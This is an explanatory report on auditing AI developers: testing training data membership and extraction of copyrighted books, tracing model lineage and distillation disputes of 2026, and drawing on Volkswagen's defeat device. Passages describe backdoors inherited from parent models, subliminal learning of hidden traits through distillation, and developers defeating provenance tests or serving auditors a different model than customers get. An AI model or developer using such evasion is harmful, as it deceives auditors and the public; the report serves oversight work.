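Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data, so it can work on text that the model can't recite. The auditor calculates a score for the text, often based on how well the model predicts each token. The auditor can conclude almost nothing from the score alone, because a model may predict a routine weather report very well without having seen it, and do much worse on an unusual poem from its training data.

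The auditor therefore needs control texts that resemble the suspect text but were definitely not in the training data. If N controls are available, the auditor can calculate

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect text) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 controls scores as high as the suspect text, the p-value is 1/100. If the controls are a fair match, a text the model had never seen would outscore all 99 no more than 1% of the time. With only nine controls, the p-value can't fall below 10%, however high the suspect text scores.

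A newspaper that checks 10,000 articles with a test that has a 1% false positive rate should expect about 100 to test positive even if the developer used none of them. If 400 test positive, the developer probably used some of the newspaper's articles, but the newspaper can't tell from the test which ones.

Good controls are hard to find. Articles published after training ended mention new people and events, which makes them harder to predict than older articles. An auditor who uses them as controls may therefore conclude that a model memorized older articles it was never trained on. A newspaper's unpublished drafts from the same years as the older articles would be better. For some authors, no close match exists. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Arthur Conan Doyle, who is dead and so can't write new Sherlock Holmes stories. An auditor can use other mystery stories instead, but should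 disclose the substitution and draw weaker conclusions.

Neither membership inference nor extraction shows how the developer got the text. Liu and colleagues found 80 of their 81 test books in Books3 or LibGen, the pirate library also involved in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases. About 13% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words were missing from two large collections of web text. The researchers call this strong circumstantial evidence that some developers trained on pirated copies. It suggests that the models were trained on more than scattered quotations from websites, but the results would be the same if a developer had bought and scanned the books.

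### What outsiders lose when access narrows

The four commercial systems that Ahmed and colleagues tested returned text without token probabilities. An auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance that the model will produce a passage in one pass through the model. Without them, the auditor needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching a passage that the model produces 0.1% of the time. Testing all 27,000 overlapping passages in *The Great Gatsby* this way would take about 81 million requests. The auditor could test fewer passages, but might miss the ones the model had memorized.

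Losing access to token probabilities most hinders the detection of memorized passages that a model is least likely to output. Most of the text that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized from *The Da Vinci Code* was too improbable to extract in 100,000 attempts and could be detected only by using token probabilities. Common forms of membership inference also depend on these probabilities, so if a developer stops providing them, outsiders may no longer be able to run those tests.

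Fine-tuning can also reveal memorized text, as it did with Llama 3.1 405B. Cooper cites work from 2024 in which researchers extracted pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public service. If a developer closed such a service or prohibited this kind of test in its terms, outsiders would lose the method.

A developer could have good reasons to stop customers from seeing token probabilities or fine-tuning the model. Token probabilities make it easier for a rival to distill the model, and fine-tuning can weaken its safety training. These reasons apply less to a confidential audit, so if a developer withdraws these features from customers, an auditor should ask for private access to them.

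### Why courts want to see outputs

In June 2025, US judges ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training a language model on books can be fair use. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, both judges noted that the authors had not presented compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Such evidence matters because fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, and a chatbot that supplies a whole novel on request could replace a sale. The later settlement in the Anthropic case left the authors' claims over outputs open, so such evidence could still help them.

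Extraction alone doesn't prove that kind of harm. Extracting a slightly flawed copy of a Harry Potter novel from Claude cost $120, and few readers would pay that when they could buy the book for much less. The Gemini extraction is a more realistic threat to sales because it cost only $2.44, although that copy was missing almost a quarter of the text. Cooper warns against treating memorization, extraction and market harm as the same thing.

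A different legal argument is that the model itself is a copy. A German court accepted this argument when GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court ruled that both the extracted text and the text memorized in the model can infringe copyright. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was appealing.

In England, Getty Images lost on this point against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Copyright applies country by country, so an English court can't rule on copying during training abroad, but it can rule on a model available in England if the model contains copies. Liu and colleagues quote the High Court's November 2025 finding that Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained", and argue that the court might have decided differently if it had seen proof of stored copies. That is plausible,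 but evidence about novels in language models wouldn't have settled what Stable Diffusion contained. Higher courts may change the German or English ruling, so an auditor should check for appeals before relying on either.

In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues note that US courts can order the destruction of infringing material, and that a court could do this to a model it finds to be an infringing copy, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. They also note that a copy inside the weights may matter legally even if nobody has a practical way to extract it. Under that argument, filtering the outputs wouldn't remove the infringement, but it could stop the author whose work was copied from finding it.

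### Protecting authors or removing evidence

A filter that blocks copied text protects authors, since it stops users from getting their books for free. Developers also have a legal incentive to use one. The US Copyright Office said in its 2025 report on AI training that effective limits on a model's outputs can make the amount copied in training weigh less against fair use. Liu and colleagues compare this to the Google Books lawsuit, where the court was impressed by the security that kept users from reading whole scanned books.

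The same filter hides the evidence an author would need to sue. A developer could install one mainly to hide this evidence and still truthfully say it protects copyright. The filter would behave the same way whatever the developer's motive, so an auditor can't infer the motive from the refusals.

The best test is to ask the developer for the customer version of the model with its filters switched off, the base model from before it was trained as an assistant, and token probabilities for both. The developer can provide these through a controlled interface, and the auditor can report match lengths and rates without publishing the text. Protecting authors is no reason to refuse, because the test would not give readers free access to books. A developer might still refuse for fear that a court could later obtain the results, but refusing for that reason would confirm that the filter also keeps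 evidence out of reach.

With that access, the auditor can report how likely the model is to recite each passage with and without the refusal layer. In the earlier example, the chance of at least one recitation in 100 attempts would be 63% without the layer and 2% with it. The 63% is evidence of what the model stores, and reporting the 2% as well gives the developer fair credit for reducing what customers can get.

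An auditor could also use a log of the filter's blocked answers to see which books the model had begun to reproduce and how often. To recognize a book, a filter usually needs a copy of the text or fingerprints made from it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked an answer in Liu and colleagues' tests, it sometimes returned the book's title and the location of the match. They conclude that Google keeps copies of these books in the systems that run Gemini. But Google may keep only fingerprints, or use copies it holds for another product, so these notices don't prove that it trained on a particular file.

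An auditor should ask for that log, the date of each version of the filter, and a sample of outputs from before the developer installed the filter, like the early chat logs OpenAI had to produce in the New York Times case. A developer that wants to protect authors has a reason to keep these records, since they show whether the filter works. If the developer keeps detailed logs of everything the filter blocks except copyrighted text, the auditor should ask who made that choice and when.

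The timing and scope of a filter are weaker clues. A developer that blocks a publisher's articles the week after receiving a complaint may be hiding evidence, but it is also doing what the publisher asked. The auditor should be more suspicious if the filter covers only works named in lawsuits and lets the model recite similar books by authors who haven't sued. Even then, the developer might have started with the works it knew about, and internal messages would be better evidence of its reasons. The auditor should also check whether the filter treats known testers differently from ordinary customers.

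## Establishing which model a system was built from

A developer can download an open model, train it a little further and release it under a new name. It can also train its own model on answers from a rival's model. In both cases the new model derives partly from an earlier one, and the developer may prefer not to reveal this.

### Why a developer might hide a model's parent

A developer might hide which model it built on to avoid that model's licence terms. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained it from scratch. The licence might have barred commercial use or required the startup to share its revenue. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what training from scratch does, and the startup also takes credit for work it didn't do.

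A developer may also have broken another company's rules on distillation or access. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to its Claude models in China, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A Chinese developer that trained on Claude's answers could hardly say so without admitting it had got around the restriction.

Some customers distrust models from particular countries. An American company that built its system on a Chinese model might not disclose this for fear of losing government or corporate clients, even if the licence allows the use. A developer can also have an innocent reason for not naming the model, such as a confidentiality clause in a supply contract.

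### The EU's one-third test

The model a system was built from can also affect its developer's legal duties. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it changes the model significantly. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) suggests, as a rough test, treating a modification as significant if it used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A company above that threshold must document its changes and publish a summary of the data it added, which a company below it normally doesn't have to do.

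If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the parent model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a parent with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other parent. Suppose the parent took 9 × 10^24 operations and has no systemic risk. The true threshold is 3 × 10^24, but the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly 90 times lower. This gives the modifier a reason to find out the real figure or, if dishonest, to overestimate it.

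A developer can also benefit from hiding the parent model entirely. Suppose it takes a systemic-risk model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with another 5 × 10^24, about 42% of the original. If the developer names the parent, it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and must assess those risks and report serious incidents. If it claims to have trained the model from scratch with 5 × 10^24 operations, the model appears to be at half the level at which regulators presume systemic risk. To apply the test, an auditor needs to verify both the parent and the two computation figures.

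The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines aren't legally binding. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates guidelines on the same subject to 2026, so an auditor should check the current wording before relying on the one-third figure.

### What a model inherits

A model can inherit flaws from the model it was built from. Suppose a security researcher finds a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes misbehavior, in a popular open model. Every company using a version of that model needs to know, but a company that bought a renamed version may not realize the warning applies to it. Nikolić and colleagues give this as one reason to test for lineage, including inside large organizations whose teams may have lost track of which models they built on.

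Distillation can pass on traits in a much less obvious way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. Although the training data contained no references to cats, the student sometimes picked up the obsession and, when asked for its favourite animal, gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

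Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers later showed it in one of Google's Gemma models. A fondness for cats is harmless, but if a dangerous trait can spread the same way, an auditor could read every training example and find nothing wrong. The auditor would need to know which model wrote the examples and what was wrong with that model.

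The 2026 paper disputes the cause of the effect, which may depend on LoRA. This form of fine-tuning reduces the computing resources needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the effect does depend on LoRA, it may be much less of a concern for models trained in other ways, so an auditor should record how the developer trained the student as well as which teacher it used.

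Anthropic raises the opposite worry, that a model distilled without permission is unlikely to keep its teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer that wants another model's coding skills can collect its answers about code without collecting its refusals to help build weapons. But Anthropic gives no measurements to support this, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

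### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American coding-tool company, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. The launch materials presented the model as Cursor's own and named no outside base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. A developer known as Fynn then noticed that responses from Cursor's programming interface contained an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

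Cursor admitted that it had built its model from Kimi. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss" and said the company would be clearer about the origins of future models. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, said Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, so Cursor doesn't appear to have broken a licence. An auditor should ask about disclosure and permission separately, because a developer can fail on one and not the other.

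Nobody has shown that Cursor meant to hide the base model. It had a possible motive, since it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives this as the reason Cursor needed its own model. But Cursor later published a paper on how it trained Composer 2, and it followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the recipe starts from Kimi K2.5's weights and adds further training on a large code dataset.

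Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the final model's training computation came from Kimi, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as the original. That is about nine times the EU threshold for counting as a provider, which is one third of the original model's training computation. The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of pretraining only, but Cursor would still be far above the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would therefore count as a provider and have to summarize the data it added. Cursor has not disclosed the data it added for Composer 2.5.

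Fynn's discovery depended on luck, because Cursor could easily have removed the identifier. If a company did remove it, an auditor would have only the model's files or its answers to examine.

### Comparing files and weights

If both models are available to download, the auditor can start with their configuration files, which list details such as the number and size of the layers. The auditor can then compare the tokenizers, which split text into tokens. If their vocabularies are identical and unusual, that is a good reason to look further, but it isn't proof of copying, because developers often openly reuse one another's designs and tokenizers.

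A model may have been built from another model's weights even if their configurations differ. The developers of SOLAR 10.7B built it from Mistral-7B's weights, expanding the model from 32 layers to 48. *FNF* (2026) uses it as an example of weight repackaging, which means changing a model's structure while reusing its weights. SOLAR's parent is known, but a developer could do the same secretly.

Weights provide much better evidence. Training normally starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. An auditor can therefore measure how closely two models' weights agree, layer by layer, and compare the result with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. A strong match is hard to explain unless one model came from the other or both came from a third.

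A developer can sometimes hide which model a system was built from by altering the weights enough to defeat a simple comparison without changing the model's answers. Newer methods use patterns that are harder to disguise. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares two models by how strong the main directions in each layer's weights are and how well they line up. The comparison is meant to distinguish models with separate origins from models in the same series and from models fine-tuned from the same base.

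These methods produce a similarity score, which is meaningless without a baseline. For example, *FNF* reports a score of 0.5752 for one pair of related models, but this is informative only because models from other families scored clearly lower. An audit report should therefore include the suspect pair's score, the scores of unrelated pairs, and how often the method wrongly matched unrelated models.

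A developer can also plant a mark in its own model before release, such as an odd response to a secret phrase, and look for it in other models later. This works only for models marked in advance. Nikolić and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken such marks, and people can deliberately remove some of them. A system without the mark may therefore still have been built from the marked model.

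### Testing lineage through a model's answers

Most commercial developers don't release their weights. Nikolić and colleagues designed a test for this situation that needs only black-box access. The auditor:

1. writes a set of short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to"
2. sends them to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated models used as controls
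3. counts how often the suspect's first token matches the parent's, and how often it matches each control's
4. checks whether the match with the parent is significantly higher than the match with every control.

The last step corrects for the number of comparisons, because an auditor who compares enough models will eventually find a high match by chance.

The researchers tried this on hundreds of models from the hosting site Hugging Face. The table shows precision, the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall, the share of derived models the test identified.

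| Prompts per model | Models of 1–4 billion parameters: precision / recall | Models under 1 billion: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 81% | 95% / 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% / 86% | 94% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 89% | 92% / 77% |

Testing with more prompts caught more derived models but also produced more false accusations. A few hundred prompts reveal only strong similarities, which usually come from shared lineage, while thousands also reveal weaker similarities between models with no shared lineage. When the auditor suspected a particular parent model and tested only that one, precision was close to 100%.

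The choice of controls matters a lot. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialists in medicine and code. A general chatbot is a poor control for a medical model. Two medical models may agree on a symptom because both learned medicine, so the auditor should compare the suspect with other medical models.

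*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes instead. Scholars have long traced the ancestry of manuscripts by the variants that one scribe copied from another, and this test applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions. The auditor finds questions on which the parent model confidently gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, and keeps those on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. The suspect model then answers those questions.

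One demonstration used the base model Qwen-2.5-7B as the parent. On 40 questions chosen this way, the parent's assistant version gave the same answer as the parent 39 times. A separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, matched the parent 10 times, about as often as random guessing would with four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the assistant version and 21 for the separate model, because both often gave the right answer.

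Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs in a test of 770 pairs of models, and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs. The related models had been modified in various ways, so the signal often survives further training. When the researchers varied how the suspect model was deployed, Stemma identified 93.5% of the related pairs at the same false positive rate. The auditor needs the parent model's token probabilities to choose the questions, but needs only text from the suspect model.

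As with membership inference, false positives add up over many tests. If an auditor screens 10,000 pairs of models and 100 of them are related, the test would flag about 88 related pairs and 99 unrelated ones, so more than half the flags would be wrong. If the auditor instead tested only pairs it had good reason to suspect, and half of them were related, about 99% of the flags would be right. Screening is therefore best used to decide which developers to question.

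Neither test is designed for a developer who is trying to beat it. Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work, and Zhang and colleagues assume the developer doesn't know the questions and hasn't altered the model to avoid them. An auditor should keep the questions secret and send them from accounts the developer can't easily recognize. Even then, if the developer has a lot to hide, a negative result is weak evidence that the system wasn't built from the suspected model.

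A developer can also erase the similarity through extensive training, without intending to deceive anyone. Composer 2 received about three times as much training on top of Kimi as Kimi itself had received, so a test of its answers might have missed the connection. The models in Nikolić and colleagues' study had at most 4 billion parameters, and most had probably been modified far less than Composer 2.

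### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts to a suspect model. Unrelated models agree with it 30% of the time, but one possible parent agrees 38% of the time. If the 30% is a known, fixed rate, chance would move the result by about √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is therefore 5.5 times the usual variation:

z = (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.0145 ≈ 5.5

An unrelated model would reach a z that high by chance about once in 60 million tests.

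In practice the auditor doesn't know the 30% exactly. If it comes from a control model that answered the same number of prompts, it has an error of its own. The usual formula for comparing two measured rates, which Nikolić and colleagues' test relies on, uses their average, 34%:

z = (0.38 − 0.30) / √(2 × 0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000) ≈ 3.8

The chance of a gap this large between equally similar models is now about 1 in 12,500. That is still small, but it is thousands of times larger than in the first calculation.

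If the auditor had no particular parent in mind and picked this one because it was the closest of 200 candidates, the threshold should be stricter, because each comparison could produce a match by chance. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 200, which gives 0.025%, or a z of about 3.5. Both versions of the result pass, the second only narrowly. If the parent had agreed with the suspect 37% of the time instead of 38%, z would have been 3.3 and the result would have failed.

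Passing the test doesn't prove that one model was built from the other. A small probability rules out luck as an explanation for the gap, but the two models may agree because they learned from similar text. Many developers train on Common Crawl, and some use the same published sets of worked answers. Two models can also resemble each other because both were trained on the outputs of the same third model.

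The best check is to find controls that share the suspected parent's training data, languages and purpose. If one of them agrees with the suspect 37% of the time, the gap shrinks to one point and z falls to about 0.5. Sending more prompts wouldn't fix the problem. With 100,000 prompts, the same one-point gap would give a z of 4.6, but the gap could still reflect a slightly closer match in training data.

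The test also can't show which model came first, because agreement is the same in both directions. Release dates help, although a company may have had private access to a model before its release. If the developer says it trained the model from scratch, the auditor can ask for early checkpoints, which will write gibberish if the model started from random numbers. An honest developer that kept these checkpoints can easily provide them.

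### The distillation accusations of 2026

The biggest lineage disputes of 2026 concern distillation, which leaves no copied weights to find. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. That month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

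Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

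Accusations of distillation grew over the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). On 8 September, three US security agencies named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The advisory called distillation the "critical core" of how Chinese companies develop their models (SecureWorld, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

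EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarizes new figures that Anthropic published in September. The figures cover different periods, which makes the totals hard to compare, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
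| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

If both of Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are right, at least 122 million exchanges either took place after the June count or had not yet been linked to Alibaba at that point. An auditor should ask which, because a change in how Anthropic attributes exchanges could also change the figures for the other companies.

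All these accusations remain contested. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Alibaba had not responded when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked for comment in June for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence when similar US claims about Kimi K3 surfaced in July.

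The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method. The Olmo 3 team, for example, openly trained its model on other models' answers. But Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms, which the ministry's argument doesn't address. Not every Chinese developer seems to have considered distilling rivals' models acceptable, either. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

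### What would settle a distillation claim

An accuser has to establish that someone collected the answers, that the accused developer was behind it, and that the developer trained a model on those answers. Anthropic's server logs are good evidence of the collection. Its claim about who was behind it is plausible but harder for outsiders to check, because the February post gives totals and conclusions without the logs. Anthropic also says resellers mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which makes it easier to blame the wrong company or overstate the total.

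The evidence of training is the weakest. A company might send millions of questions to a rival's model to compare that model with its own, or because its engineers use the rival's model to write code. Anthropic says the prompts don't look like normal use because they are repetitive and focus on a few valuable skills. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model is also consistent with Anthropic's account, but a company testing its competitors might do the same.

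Similar writing doesn't prove that one model was built from another. A model may identify itself as Claude because its developer trained it on Claude's answers, or because its training data includes web pages containing thousands of chats people had with Claude. A provenance test could also wrongly indicate distillation when two models were only trained on some of the same data.

An independent auditor with access to both companies' records could get much stronger evidence. Anthropic could give the auditor a random sample of long answers sent to the suspect accounts, and the auditor could search for them in the accused developer's training data. If 900 out of 1,000 appeared there word for word, there would be little doubt that the data included answers from Anthropic's model. The developer's records of where it got each example might show whether it collected the answers itself or bought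 them from a vendor that had hidden the source.

A developer that offers its model in the EU must name, in the public summary of its training data, any marketed model that generated its synthetic data. If the auditor found Claude's answers in the training data and the summary didn't mention Claude, the developer would have broken that rule, whether or not it had also broken Anthropic's terms.

Finding nothing would be less conclusive, because the developer might have rewritten the answers or withheld the relevant files. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers against a set of criteria. The developer could have used those grades to decide which of its own model's answers to reward. Claude would then have influenced the new model even though none of its text appeared in the training data. To detect that, the auditor would need the code and logs from the training run,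 which would show where each score came from.

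## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An auditor's findings about a model's training data, memorized text or lineage may not hold for customers who get a different version from the one the auditor examined. Car regulators faced a similar problem on a large scale when Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran cleanly in the laboratory but polluted heavily on the road.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

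Regulators test a new car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds called a drive cycle. A fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what the test will involve.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the US, which was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they decided they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software that recognized the published drive cycles used in emissions tests. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. At other times it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the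 NOx limit.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that each car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made detection more reliable by adding a check on the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars through an update and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

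The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected cars in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016. The EPA missed the software for years because its laboratory tests followed the schedules the software was designed to detect. Repeating those tests would have produced more clean results. According to Fox Business' *Audit*, outside experts later told the agency's internal auditors that regulators had overlooked no clear red flags.

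### What the road tests found

The discovery came from a small project in which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, in cities and up and down mountain roads. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

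| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under half the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on rural hills | Not tested |

The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the road results, since NOx is usually highest just after a cold start. Car C, also a diesel, stayed within the limit on most of the same routes, which made the other cars' results harder to excuse. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches under cruise control, so a road test made up only of easy driving could have missed the problem.

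Thompson and colleagues didn't name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

The study showed a discrepancy, but regulators still had to find the cause. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the EPA, ran its own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in September 2015 the company admitted the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests.

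Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, to obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to importing cars by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. The company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, in addition to settlements worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and the environmental harm. The total in the US was about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. Volkswagen also had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years and test its cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it.

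### Lawful tuning to the test

Car makers can also improve their test results without hidden software. They can choose gear ratios that suit the speeds in the drive cycle, or submit a car with low-friction tyres and little optional equipment. These choices are lawful if the rules allow them.

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee found that such gaming of European carbon dioxide ratings had increased sharply. They also found that buyers probably gained from it overall, even if the ratings misled them about fuel use, because gaming costs less than better engineering and manufacturers pass on some of the savings in lower prices. The climate does not benefit, however. Agence Europe reports that, according to the EU's Court of Auditors, new cars' average real-world carbon dioxide emissions did not fall between 2009 and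 2019, although the official figures appeared to comply with the rules.

A gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove fraud. The ICCT (2014) collected road data on 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. A 2017 study publicized by the ICCT found that light diesel vehicles in major markets emitted on average 2.3 times the NOx limits they had met in the laboratory. Lawful tuning or a test that leaves out steep hills could explain part of such a gap. In Volkswagen's case, the evidence of fraud was software that changed the car's behaviour when it detected a test, along with the company's false explanations.

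AI auditors can use the same distinction. A developer that trains its model on many practice questions in the style of a public benchmark is tuning it to the test, but customers still get the tuned model. If the developer instead sends an auditor's requests to a safer model than the one its customers use, it has built a defeat device. To find one, an auditor should look for any code or setting that changes the model's behaviour depending on who is asking.

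### How regulators changed the tests

On 25 September 2015, a week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices, and CARB told every manufacturer that it would start such tests immediately. Within six weeks, the tests had found evidence of a second device in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels. CARB (2015) estimated that this device could affect about 1,600 vehicles in California, and Volkswagen soon admitted that all its US 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had one. Volkswagen knew the tests were coming but couldn't change cars it had already sold in time to pass them.

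The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) concluded that new controls gave reasonable assurance of detecting fraud. The Hill's *Watchdog* reported that the office wanted further improvements.

The EU made broader changes. It replaced its old laboratory cycle, added a road test for NOx and required member states to check cars already in use, according to Powertrain International's *Dieselgate. The European Court of Auditors gave its opinion*. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019) also covers new enforcement powers for the European Commission and a role for third-party tests. EUbusiness reported that the auditors welcomed the reforms but warned that checks on cars in use would depend on how well each country carried them out, that manufacturers might find ways around the new tests, and that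 few outsiders could afford to run their own.

Better tests for new cars also did little about the old ones. The campaign group Transport & Environment said in 2019 that most of Europe's worst-polluting recent diesels were still on the road unrepaired. A regulator that finds a defeat device therefore needs the power to make the company fix the cars it has already sold.

### Three cases from Meta

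In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The score, which ranked second, came from an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation, not the version developers could download. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Meta's announcement had described the scored model as an experimental chat version, but a reader could easily have missed this.

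In the second case, Facebook gave academics data on how people interacted with links on its site. The Washington Post reported in September 2021 that the data left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity didn't reveal a political leaning. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found the gap by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published the month before. Facebook apologized and said the cause was a technical error. Nothing in the comparison contradicts that, but an omission like this can ruin a study whether or not it is deliberate.

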